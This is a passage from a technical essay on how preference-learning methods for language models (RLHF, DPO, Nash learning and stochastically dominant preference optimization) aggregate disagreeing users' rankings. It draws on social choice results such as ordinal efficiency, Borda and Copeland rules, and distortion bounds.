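The test also works for many people who don't maximise expected utility. *Probabilistic Assignment* (Cho 2012) shows that it works for anyone who welcomes every shift of probability from an output to one they rank higher, and whose preferences are transitive (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C). When one policy dominates another, a series of such shifts turns the dominated policy into the dominant one, so a person who welcomes each shift must welcome the whole change. This includes people who care above all about the chance of their favourite output, and people who care above all about avoiding their least favourite.

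The test doesn't account for people who dislike randomness itself. A user who always gets b may prefer that to a small chance of something better and b otherwise. Some users of a language model probably value consistent answers this much, so the test can approve a change that they would reject.

### A guarantee for everyone at once

If a new policy dominates the baseline for every person, then nobody's expected utility falls under any utilities that fit people's rankings. So no nondecreasing social welfare function of these expected utilities falls either. A developer can approve the change without measuring anyone's utility, comparing utilities between people or choosing a welfare function.

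No weaker condition gives this guarantee, because if some Pₖ falls for Ana, she loses under some utility function that fits her ranking.

With m outputs and n people, the test takes n(m − 1) comparisons. They are linear in the probabilities, so a developer can also use them as constraints when training a language model. The guarantee covers what people can expect from the policy before it produces an output, so Ana may still receive a worse answer on a particular day than the old policy would have given her.

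### Similar and opposite rankings

How many new policies pass the test depends on how much people's rankings agree. Suppose the baseline policy gives a, b and c with probability one third each. With three outputs, a new policy dominates the baseline for someone if it makes their favourite no less likely and their last choice no more likely.

Suppose first that Ana ranks the outputs a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, a, c. Ana requires that a keep at least a third of the probability, Ben requires the same for b, and both require that c have no more than a third. Probability can therefore move from c to a and b in any proportion. Dropping c and splitting its share evenly gives each user their favourite half the time and never their last choice.

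The test doesn't determine how to split c's share. The model could also give all of it to a, making the policy two thirds a and one third b, or all of it to b. Each of these policies dominates the baseline for both users, but Ana does better with more of a and Ben with more of b.

Now suppose Ana still ranks them a, b, c, but Ben ranks them c, b, a. Ana requires at least a third for a and at most a third for c. Ben requires at least a third for c and at most a third for a. So a and c must each keep exactly a third, which leaves a third for b, and none of the three shares can change.

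This doesn't mean that nothing would help. Let each user's favourite be worth 1, their last choice 0, and b the same amount to both:

| Policy | Each user's expected utility if b is worth 0.9 | If b is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Always b | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a or c, evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model should always give b if both users see it as a good compromise, and never give b if both see it as hardly better than their last choice. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer who has only the rankings can't guarantee that either change will help. Both changes therefore fail the test, even though either one might be a change that both users would have welcomed.

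### When no guaranteed improvement is left

Economists have studied what we can say about a policy once it has no such improvement left. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, looked at lotteries that give each person one object, such as a room. They defined a lottery as *ordinally efficient* if no other lottery stochastically dominates it for everyone. (A lottery that leaves each person's probabilities unchanged doesn't count.)

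Ordinal efficiency rules out some popular methods, such as assigning rooms by letting people pick in a random order. This method never produces a wasteful assignment, but Manea (2009) recounts that Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a case with four people in which another lottery dominates it for all of them.

Suppose four people choose rooms in a random order. Ana and Ben rank the rooms 1, 2, 3, 4, while Cleo and Dan rank them 2, 1, 4, 3. If Ana and Ben pick first and second, one of them takes room 2, which Cleo and Dan like best. Likewise, Cleo or Dan takes room 1 if they pick first and second. Over all possible orders, Ana gets rooms 1 to 4 with probabilities 5/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 1/12. All four would do better if one coin toss decided which of Ana and Ben gets room 1 and which gets room 3, and another did the same for Cleo and Dan with rooms 2 and 4. Ana's chance of getting her favourite room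 would rise from 5/12 to 1/2, her chance of getting one of her top two would stay at 1/2, and her chance of getting her last choice would fall from 1/12 to zero. The other three would gain in the same way.

Ordinal efficiency also makes sense when everybody shares one policy, and there too the improvements can be hard to spot. Suppose four users rank four outputs as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
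|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | c | b | d |
| Ben | a | d | b | c |
| Cleo | b | c | a | d |
| Dan | b | d | a | c |

The baseline outputs c or d with equal probability, so everyone gets either their second or their fourth choice. Choosing a or b with equal probability instead gives everyone either their first or their third choice, which dominates the baseline for all four people. A developer who looked only for single outputs that everybody prefers would miss this improvement, because neither a nor b ranks above c for everyone (Ana prefers c to b, and Cleo prefers c to a), and neither ranks above d for everyone.

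Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, use an example of this kind to show that mixing two ordinally efficient policies can produce an inefficient one. Always giving c is ordinally efficient, and so is always giving d, but mixing them is not. They also prove that ordinal efficiency depends only on which outputs have positive probability, not on the size of those probabilities. So even a policy that gives c 99 per cent of the time and d 1 per cent can be improved by replacing 1 per cent of each with a and b.

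### Efficient for some utilities

An ordinally efficient policy is always Pareto efficient for at least one set of utilities that fit people's rankings. McLennan (2002), in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, proved this for the assignment of objects, and Carroll (2010), in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*, proved it for any finite set of outputs. The converse is easy to prove, because if a policy is efficient for some utilities that fit the rankings, no other policy can be better under all utilities that fit the rankings.

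The harder direction of the theorem may seem surprising, because ordinal efficiency implies only that, for each alternative policy, someone might object to it. The theorem gives a single set of utilities under which no alternative is a Pareto improvement.

We can see why with linear programming, the theory of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Compared with an ordinally efficient policy, no policy that lowers nobody's top-k probabilities can have a higher total of these probabilities, summed over all people and every k, because it would dominate the original policy. The original policy therefore maximises this total under the constraint that no top-k probability falls. The theory then gives a multiplier of zero or more for each top-k probability's constraint. If we weight each top-k probability by 1 plus its multiplier, the original policy has the highest weighted total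 among all policies, including those that the constraints excluded.

By the staircase formula, a weighted sum of a person's top-k probabilities equals that person's expected utility, up to a constant, with the step heights as weights. The step heights are all positive, so the utilities fit the rankings. Our policy maximises the sum of everyone's expected utilities, so it is Pareto efficient.

Aziz and colleagues use a linear program to find an ordinally efficient policy that dominates a given baseline, and utilities for which that policy is efficient. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also extend the theorem to a broad class of preferences that violate expected utility theory, including some cyclic ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

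When Ana and Ben have opposite rankings, the baseline of one third each is ordinally efficient. The theorem's utilities put b exactly halfway between best and worst for both users, so every output has the same total value of 1 and no change can help one user without hurting the other. This is a special case, because whenever the values that Ana and Ben put on b don't add up to exactly 1, some other policy is better for both. The three outputs then form a triangle on a graph of their utilities, and the baseline is strictly inside it, so a small change in the policy can raise both utilities.

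Carroll sees the theorem as a justification for ordinal efficiency when preferences are only partly known, because an ordinally efficient policy may actually be efficient. Heo and colleagues are more critical and call the property *ambiguous efficiency*. Their criticism seems right if the question is how good a policy is, since the baseline in this example is ordinally efficient but inefficient for almost every pair of users with these rankings. Ordinal efficiency is still useful for a narrower purpose, which is to identify the policies that someone who knows only the rankings cannot guarantee to improve.

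### What a little more information can do

Carroll's theorem also covers planners who know either more or less than people's full rankings. In each case, a change is guaranteed to be an improvement if it helps under all the utilities the planner still considers possible.

Even though Ana's and Ben's rankings are completely opposed, asking them one more question can reveal a guaranteed improvement. We could ask each whether they would rather have b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. Someone prefers b if it is worth more than 0.5 to them. If both choose b, always giving b is certain to improve on the baseline for both. If both choose the coin toss, never giving b and giving a and c equally often is certain to improve on it for both. If they answer differently, no change is guaranteed to be an improvement for both.

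When we know less about people's rankings, we can guarantee that fewer changes are safe. Some school districts, for example, ask families only for their top few choices. If we knew only that a is Ana's favourite, any other output could be her last choice, so a change would be safe for her only if it didn't raise the probability of any output except a. Suppose Ana ranks the outputs a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, a, c. We can safely move probability from c to a or b because both put c last. If we knew only their favourites, we couldn't guarantee that any change was safe for both.

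### Efficient for all utilities

We could require a policy to be efficient for all utilities that fit people's rankings, rather than only for some. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) introduced this requirement for votes in which people rank the options and a lottery picks the winner. Heo and colleagues call it *unambiguous efficiency* and apply it to the assignment of objects. In terms of stochastic dominance, a policy is unambiguously efficient if every policy that changes anyone's probabilities is worse for at least one person under all utilities that fit that person's ranking.

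If people's rankings agree enough, a policy can meet the requirement and still be fair. For example, if Ana ranks the outputs a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, a, c, every mix of a and b is unambiguously efficient, including an even split.

When the two users have opposite rankings, only two policies pass, always giving a and always giving c. Each gives one user their favourite every time and the other their last choice. Any policy that sometimes gives b fails, because both users may value b at 0.1 and would then gain if the model replaced it with an even mix of a and c. A policy that mixes only a and c also fails, because if it gives a with probability t, Ana's expected value is t and Ben's is 1 − t, and both may value b more than that.

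Gibbard proved that this is a general problem for voting. A voting scheme is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by reporting a false ranking. With three or more options, a strategy-proof scheme that is always unambiguously efficient must be a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins. His proof uses the possibility that everybody might prefer a compromise like b to a lottery over their favourites.

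A weaker requirement allows a fairer result. If we require only that an option never wins when everyone ranks some other option above it, a strategy-proof scheme can draw one ballot at random, with an equal chance for each person, and choose that person's favourite. This method is ordinally efficient as long as nobody ranks two options equally. A policy that dominated it would have to give every favourite at least as much probability as this method does. Since the favourites already have all the probability, none of them could get more without another getting less.

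According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), drawing a ballot at random is the only method that is both efficient and strategy-proof when there are no ties, and no version of it keeps both properties once people may rank options equally. In voting, then, unambiguous efficiency requires replacing the draw, which gives each voter an equal chance, with a permanent dictator.

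Drawing a ballot at random is hardly an ideal of fairness either. Gibbard himself called it unattractive. When the rankings are opposite, it never picks b, however much everyone likes b, because nobody ranks b first.

### The cost to equal treatment

A planner who assigns objects has more freedom, since people can receive different things. But unambiguous efficiency still conflicts with *symmetry*, the requirement that people with the same ranking receive the same lottery.

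Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo all prefer room 1 to room 2 and room 2 to room 3. Symmetry requires that each of them get each room with probability one third. This is ordinally efficient, because one person's chance of getting the better rooms can rise only if someone else's falls. But suppose all three value room 1 at 1 and room 3 at 0, while Ana values room 2 at 0.9 and Ben and Cleo value it at 0.1. Ana's expected value is then about 0.63, and the others' is about 0.37. If Ana takes room 2 and the others toss a coin for rooms 1 and 3, Ana gets 0.9 and the others expect 0.5. All three gain, but nobody could have known this from their rankings alone.

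Heo and colleagues show that the loss grows with the size of the group. Suppose n people rank n objects in the same order, and each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst object to 1 for the best. One person values the second-best object almost as much as the best, and the remaining objects little more than the worst. Everyone else sees little difference between the second-best and the worst. Under equal shares, the first person's expected utility is about 2/n, or 0.02 in a group of 100. The others would give up their chances of the second-best object for a tiny increase in their chance of the best. After such trades, the first person's expected utility is close to 1, and nobody else is worse off. As n grows, the gain approaches the full difference between getting the worst object for certain and getting the best.

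A planner may never meet users with utilities as extreme as those in these worst cases, but unambiguous efficiency has to rule out all such cases, so it allows little randomization. Heo and colleagues prove that any two people can both have a chance of getting no more than two of the same objects. If both had a chance of getting three objects and ranked them in the same order, one person could trade some probability of the best and the worst for some of the middle one, and both might gain. In the example with three rooms, Ana and Ben can toss a coin for rooms 1 and 2, but then Cleo always gets room 3, even though she ranks the rooms the same way they do.

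If the method must also be strategy-proof and meet three technical conditions, it has to be a kind of hierarchy. People choose from what is left in groups of one or two, and only the order within a pair can be random. Heo and colleagues allow the order of later groups to depend on some features of what earlier people received, but the method never treats everyone equally.

Ordinal efficiency is easier to combine with fairness. Under Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *probabilistic serial* rule, everyone collects probability of their favourite available object at the same speed, moving on to their next favourite when it runs out. With the four rooms, Ana and Ben each collect half of room 1 and then half of room 3, which gives the better lottery directly. According to Cho, the rule is always ordinally efficient, and each person's lottery stochastically dominates everyone else's by that person's own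 ranking. However, people can sometimes gain by lying about their rankings. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, in general, no rule is ordinally efficient, strategy-proof and symmetric.

An unambiguously efficient policy is not always a guaranteed improvement on a developer's baseline. When Ana and Ben have opposite rankings and the baseline gives each output a third of the time, the only unambiguously efficient policies are always giving a, which takes away Ben's favourite, and always giving c, which takes away Ana's. A developer who knows only their rankings and has promised that neither user will lose has to keep the baseline.

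## How does training on human feedback combine people's preferences today?

Developers of language models rarely know anyone's full ranking of outputs. They collect comparisons of two answers at a time from many people, then train a single model on all the comparisons. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which all the leading labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

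### From comparisons to a new policy

RLHF starts with comparisons. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person who judges answers for the developer, picks the better one.

The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which an annotator picks answer y over answer z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

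and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If y's reward is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95 per cent. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, which means minimising the sum of

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

over all comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It is close to zero when the chosen answer has a much higher reward, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer pulls ahead. In a common design that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe, a pretrained language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numerical features, and a small final layer turns the features into a score. The reward model can therefore score answers that no annotator has seen.

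In the last step, the developer looks for a new policy π that maximises

average reward under π − λ × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the baseline policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs of the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart, so a larger λ keeps the new policy closer to the baseline. The best policy multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

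Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, uses this last formula to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove that DPO leads to the same policy as RLHF in their idealised setting.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same rewards for everybody, so it can account for disagreement only as random error. Gölz and colleagues call the imaginary person with these rewards a "mythical user". When real users disagree, fitting the mythical user's rewards amounts to holding a vote.

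### Why the vote is a Borda count

Suppose three annotators rank answer A first, B second and C third, and two annotators rank B first, C second and A third. All five always choose according to their rankings, and every pair of answers comes up equally often.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.24 |
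| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 | 0 |

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the three, where drawing the same answer counts as half a win. Borda scores rank the answers in the same order as Borda count points.

The rewards and the Borda scores agree on the order, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that they always do if each answer can have its own reward and there are enough comparisons. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the share of comparisons that y wins according to the formula, minus the share it really wins. At the minimum, these shares are equal for every answer, so

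Borda score of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over random rivals z.

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929.

In the example, the fitted rewards imply that annotators prefer B to A 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent do. Optimisation can then magnify B's lead over A. If the baseline policy gives each answer a third of the time, the new policy with λ = 1 gives B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. With λ = 0.2, it gives B 82 per cent of the time and A 18 per cent.

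Neither policy is a guaranteed improvement for all five people. With λ = 1, the two who rank A last get it more often than before, and with λ = 0.2, the three who rank A first get it less often. Moving all of C's probability to B would have left no one worse off, since all five prefer B to C, but training on the fitted rewards also changes how often the model gives A.

B leads A only because of the comparisons with C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the answers the developer draws for comparison, and A and B share the rest equally, A gets the higher reward, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This is the same violation of Arrow's independence condition that we saw with the Borda count, and more data doesn't remove it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated the preferences of political groups from Pew Research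 Center surveys and then varied how often each option came up for comparison. This changed the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option on 136. Language models are prone to this problem because they often produce the same answer in many wordings, and each wording counts as another competing answer.

Borda scores also favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups. One group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0, another has the reverse preferences, and the third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But if annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick a medium summary over each alternative 50.3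 per cent of the time, so the medium one gets the highest reward. A strong preference adds little here, because the probability of picking an answer can't exceed 100 per cent.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This turns every share above 50 per cent into 100 per cent, so answers are ranked by how many rivals they beat by majority, which is *Copeland's rule*. With our five annotators, A beats both rivals and B beats only C, so the order is now A, B, C, and the majority vote has changed which answer wins. (No finite rewards minimise the loss here, since spreading them further apart always lowers it, but the order stays the same.)

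### How a unanimous preference can lose

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count never ranks the preferred answer lower. But the proof above assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently, whereas a real reward model computes all its rewards from the same parameters. If the model is too simple, it can give a lower reward to the answer everyone prefers.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of only two features, its length and its accuracy. Every annotator values accuracy, but two thirds like long answers and one third dislike them. Answers A, B and C respond to a common prompt, and answers D and E respond to a rare one.

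| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Worth to two thirds (length + 3 × accuracy) | Worth to one third (½ × accuracy − length) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1.5 | 0.93 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.43 |

Every annotator prefers D to E. But if the data contain one comparison of D with E for every hundred comparisons of each pair among A, B and C, the fitted reward is about 0.43 × length + 0.07 × accuracy, which is higher for E than for D.

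On the common prompt, annotators split two to one on every pair. The reward fits these votes best when it rises by roughly equal amounts from C to B and from B to A, and a reward based on length alone does this. Giving accuracy more weight would widen only the gap between C and B, which would worsen the fit. Annotators' comparisons on the rare prompt are evidence that accuracy matters, but there are too few of them to outweigh that worse fit. For D to score higher than E, annotators would have to compare the two about five times for every hundred comparisons of each other pair.

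If the baseline policy gives D and E equally often, optimisation with λ = 0.1 raises E's probability to 97 per cent. Training then leaves everyone who asks the rare question worse off, so any social welfare function that includes only these people and rises with Pareto improvements will fall.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the failure can occur even if every annotator compares every pair. Their example has six outputs, three of which are near-copies of the others, and everyone agrees on how one near-copy compares with its original. The two are so similar that this comparison hardly affects the loss, so disagreements about the other outputs decide their order. The theorem covers linear reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad range of other convex losses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability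 of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note an incorrect parameter value in the proof but say that it can be corrected and the result stands.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that the problem persists for more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up, given suitable limits on their parameters. They tailor each counterexample to a model of a given size, so a larger model might handle the same data correctly. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't establish how often large reward models make this mistake.

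Better data may help more than a larger model. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, fitting a reward model gives most weight to the kinds of difference between answers that are common or large, which leaves less for the others. They show that, under further assumptions, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are all the same size. Even then, the model can go against the preference of a majority.

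Ge and colleagues instead change the voting rule. They show that any rule that produces a linear reward from only the majority's choice on each pair can violate unanimity. They then repair Copeland's rule by filling the ranking from the top, giving each position to the remaining output with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward can place there without overriding a unanimous preference. The repaired rule respects unanimity if each annotator's own ranking fits some linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and penalise the reward model for overriding unanimous or majority preferences. On a data set of real annotators' choices, their method produced 16 per cent fewer such violations than the usual fitting method.

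Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is rare among thousands of annotators. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer uses to judge answers. One answer could then do better than another on every principle and still get a lower reward.

### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfectly flexible reward model can't recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. Suppose annotators choose y over z exactly half the time. They may all be indifferent, or 10 per cent of them may value y more by 5 while the other 90 per cent value z more by 0.22. In the second case, by the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks y 99.3 per cent of the time and the second 44.5 per cent, which averages to 50 per cent. But the average utility of y is higher by 0.3. If we swap y and z, the data stay the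 same, but z has the higher average utility by 0.3.

Because σ flattens out, a utility gap of 5 has much less than five times the effect of a gap of 1 on an annotator's choices. Halpern and colleagues explain that the average cannot be obtained unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the utility gap.

Asking each person to compare the same two options more than once helps distinguish indifference from conflict, which a single comparison per person can't do. If everyone is indifferent between y and z, people who compare them twice pick y both times in 25 per cent of cases. If half the people strongly prefer y and half strongly prefer z, this happens in almost 50 per cent of cases. Applying any social welfare function that is averse to inequality requires telling indifference and conflict apart.

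It still doesn't distinguish the population in which y is better by 0.3 from its mirror image, since people pick y twice in 27.7 per cent of cases in both. To go further, we need assumptions that connect people's answers to different questions. Halpern and colleagues report two results for people whose utilities are linear in known features. First, under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, and a developer could then optimise any social welfare function. Second, in a related model, choosing the best of three answers, instead of the better of two, reveals nearly everything about the population.

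### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means that people more reliably pick the option they value more. If people pick their worst option over their best only 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6.

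No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 for β = 4.6. To see why, suppose that 2.3 per cent of people value output a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other output at 0.01. The few who want a pick it 99 per cent of the time, and the many who don't are nearly indifferent, so every pair of outputs splits 50–50. The average utility is 0.023 for a and 0.0098 for every other output, a ratio of 2.34. Nothing in the data singles out a, so with many outputs, any method will probably miss it.

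Without the KL penalty, RLHF always gives the output with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at most the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 for β = 4.6. When β is large, the distortion is at least about β, which is twice the lowest possible distortion.

When the policy must stay within a set distance of the baseline policy, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve an output c that the baseline almost never gives. The rewards of two other outputs, a and b, then depend on how often each beats c, which is a poor measure of whether a or b is better. A tiny minority that loves b can give it the higher reward, even if a has a much higher average utility. The distance limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so it moves to b instead.

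In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs in the comparisons and the outputs of the baseline policy. They show that if rewards are clipped to exclude extreme values, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible when the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. In a typical case, the distortion grows only in proportion to β and the size of the mismatch. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential loss by collecting comparisons of the baseline model's outputs. But Gölz and colleagues also found that the distortion has no upper limit if the two outputs in a comparison aren't drawn independently of each other.

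### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

No single set of rewards can represent a Condorcet cycle. If each answer in the cycle beats the next by two to one, then under the Bradley–Terry formula its reward must exceed the next one's by log 2, but the differences around a cycle must sum to zero. Dong and colleagues show that richer features can make this problem worse, because they let the reward model tell more answers apart and so expose more cycles. In their experiments, feature sets of intermediate size often fit best. This probably reflects limited data or the restrictions they placed on the rewards, since richer features can always reproduce the scores from coarser ones.

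We can also combine preferences without rewards, using a *maximal lottery* over outputs. If we draw one output from this lottery and one from any other lottery, and show both to a random person, that person prefers the maximal lottery's output at least half the time. Such a lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. For the cycle above, it gives each answer a third of the time. If one output beats every other by majority, the lottery always gives that output.

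*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies, typically earlier versions of itself, with the same kind of penalty for moving away from the baseline. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion exactly matches the lower bound for any baseline policy, penalty size or choice of comparisons.

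Their proof is short. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(β) − ½)/β. The curve σ lies close enough to a straight line that, for any two policies,

(chance that people prefer the first policy's output) − ½ ≤ β × (U(first)/4 − ℓ × U(second)).

Now let the first policy be the one Nash learning produces and the second the one with the highest average utility. The first policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy, so the left-hand side is not negative. The highest average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the average utility of the Nash learning policy, or 2.34 times when β = 4.6.

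These bounds apply to the average over all users and guarantee nothing for any particular person. For our five annotators, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, which two of them rank last. *Groupwise distortion* results, such as those in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), apply the idea to separate groups.

Even average utility may fall below the baseline policy's. A distortion of 2.34 guarantees 43 per cent of the best achievable average utility, and the baseline may already have more than that. Nash learning does guarantee that a random user prefers the new policy's output to the baseline's at least half the time, because the baseline is one of the policies it is compared against. This majority guarantee still allows large losses for everyone else.

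An option with a better worst case can still do worse in other cases. If our five annotators value their first, second and last choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, A has an average utility of 0.6, and B, the Borda winner, has 0.7.

### Average utility as a target

Shirali and colleagues ask which target makes sense if comparisons are all we have. They require a target to rank the outputs the same way under every set of utilities that fits people's choices, because many different sets do. Under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement. Of these, they recommend the plain average because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

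The result resembles d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem that weighted sums are the only social welfare functions left when we can compare people's gains in utility but not their levels of utility. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, choices depend only on differences in utility, so we can't infer levels from them.

This argument has two weak points. First, it assumes a common unit of utility, and here the unit comes from how consistently people choose. If Ana and Ben care equally about an answer but Ben makes more careless mistakes, the formula gives him the smaller utility gap, so his preferences count for less. Second, the argument covers only targets that depend on each output's utilities in isolation. Differences in utility are meaningful in this model, including each person's gain or loss compared with the baseline policy, so a rule that forbids losses or maximises the smallest gain doesn't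 depend on where we set the zero of anyone's utility scale.

Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn even the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also consider two richer kinds of data. With one of them, the developer knows which pairs of choices came from the same person, and can use this to estimate how much people disagree and approximately correct DPO's loss.

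If someone from every type of user judges every pair, a developer can learn the best policy exactly by keeping only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one type values y more than z by 3 and another values z more than y by 1. They both pick y with probability σ(3) × σ(−1), or 25.6 per cent, and both pick z with probability 3.5 per cent. The ratio of these probabilities is about 7.4, or e², where the exponent is the sum of the two utility differences, 3 − 1. The developer can therefore work out the sum, and so the average, from the unanimous choices.

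In this example, the developer has to discard 71 per cent of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on such data and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, for three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model, trained on one random user's choice per pair, agreed with the true average on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. Training on unanimous choices raised this to 93.9 per cent. For policies trained with DPO, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. These gains are modest and required many more judgments, since the simulated users had to judge each pair repeatedly until all three agreed.

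Shirali and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the results. This takes more computing and storage, and the developer has to know which type each annotator belongs to. But with separate reward models, the developer can check whether a new policy leaves any type of user worse off, which the average alone can't show.

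## Has a policy been trained to improve for every user?

A developer with a separate reward model for each type of user can check whether a finished policy makes any of them worse off. The developer can instead build this requirement into training, so that the policy shifts probability only in ways that leave no type of user worse off. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, did this for two simulated users on a small navigation task, and both users gained. No comparable experiment with a language model and real users seems to exist yet.

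### How the method works

Stochastically dominant preference optimization, or SDPO, needs a baseline policy and people's rankings of its outputs. It doesn't estimate anyone's rewards. Training repeats these steps:

1. The baseline policy produces a batch of outputs, and each ranker orders the batch from best to worst.
2. The algorithm gives every output in the batch an equal share of probability, then goes through the rankers in random order. On each ranker's turn, it moves probability to that ranker's favourite from the outputs that all rankers place below it. Repeating this with other random orders produces a target distribution π*.
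3. Training adjusts the policy π to increase the sum of π*(y) × log π(y) over the batch, which makes outputs with a high target probability more likely.

The second step can't hurt any ranker. If everyone ranks one output above another, moving probability from the lower one to the higher one never reduces anyone's chance of getting one of their top k outputs, for any k. The target therefore stochastically dominates the equal split for every ranker.

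Farajzadeh and colleagues illustrate the idea with two rankings of eight outputs, here called A to H:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben's ranking | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Always giving B, an obvious compromise, isn't guaranteed to help either user, because neither would ever get their favourite. SDPO moves an output's share only to one that both users prefer. If Ana's turn comes first, A receives the shares of G and H, the only outputs that both users rank below A, and rises from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent. If Ben's turn comes first, F receives them instead. Averaged over the two orders, A and F get 25 per cent each, B to E keep 12.5 per cent each, and G and H get nothing.

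Both users also rank C, D and E below B, so moving those three shares to B would be safe too. But B is nobody's favourite, and the published description covers only moves to favourites. It doesn't specify whether the algorithm goes on to second and third choices.

### From a batch to a policy

A target covers only one batch, but under ideal conditions the guarantee extends to the whole policy. Let q(y) be the target's probability for output y, averaged over all batches. The training objective, averaged in the same way, is the sum of q(y) × log π(y) over all outputs, which is highest when the policy π equals q.

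In each batch, the target gives every ranker's top outputs at least as much probability as the equal split does, and this remains true after averaging over batches. The equal splits average to the baseline policy because the batches are sampled from it. So q stochastically dominates the baseline for every ranker.

This argument requires many batches, rankers who order two outputs the same way in every batch, and a policy flexible enough to match q. A neural network will usually match q only approximately, because changing its behaviour in one situation also changes its behaviour in others.

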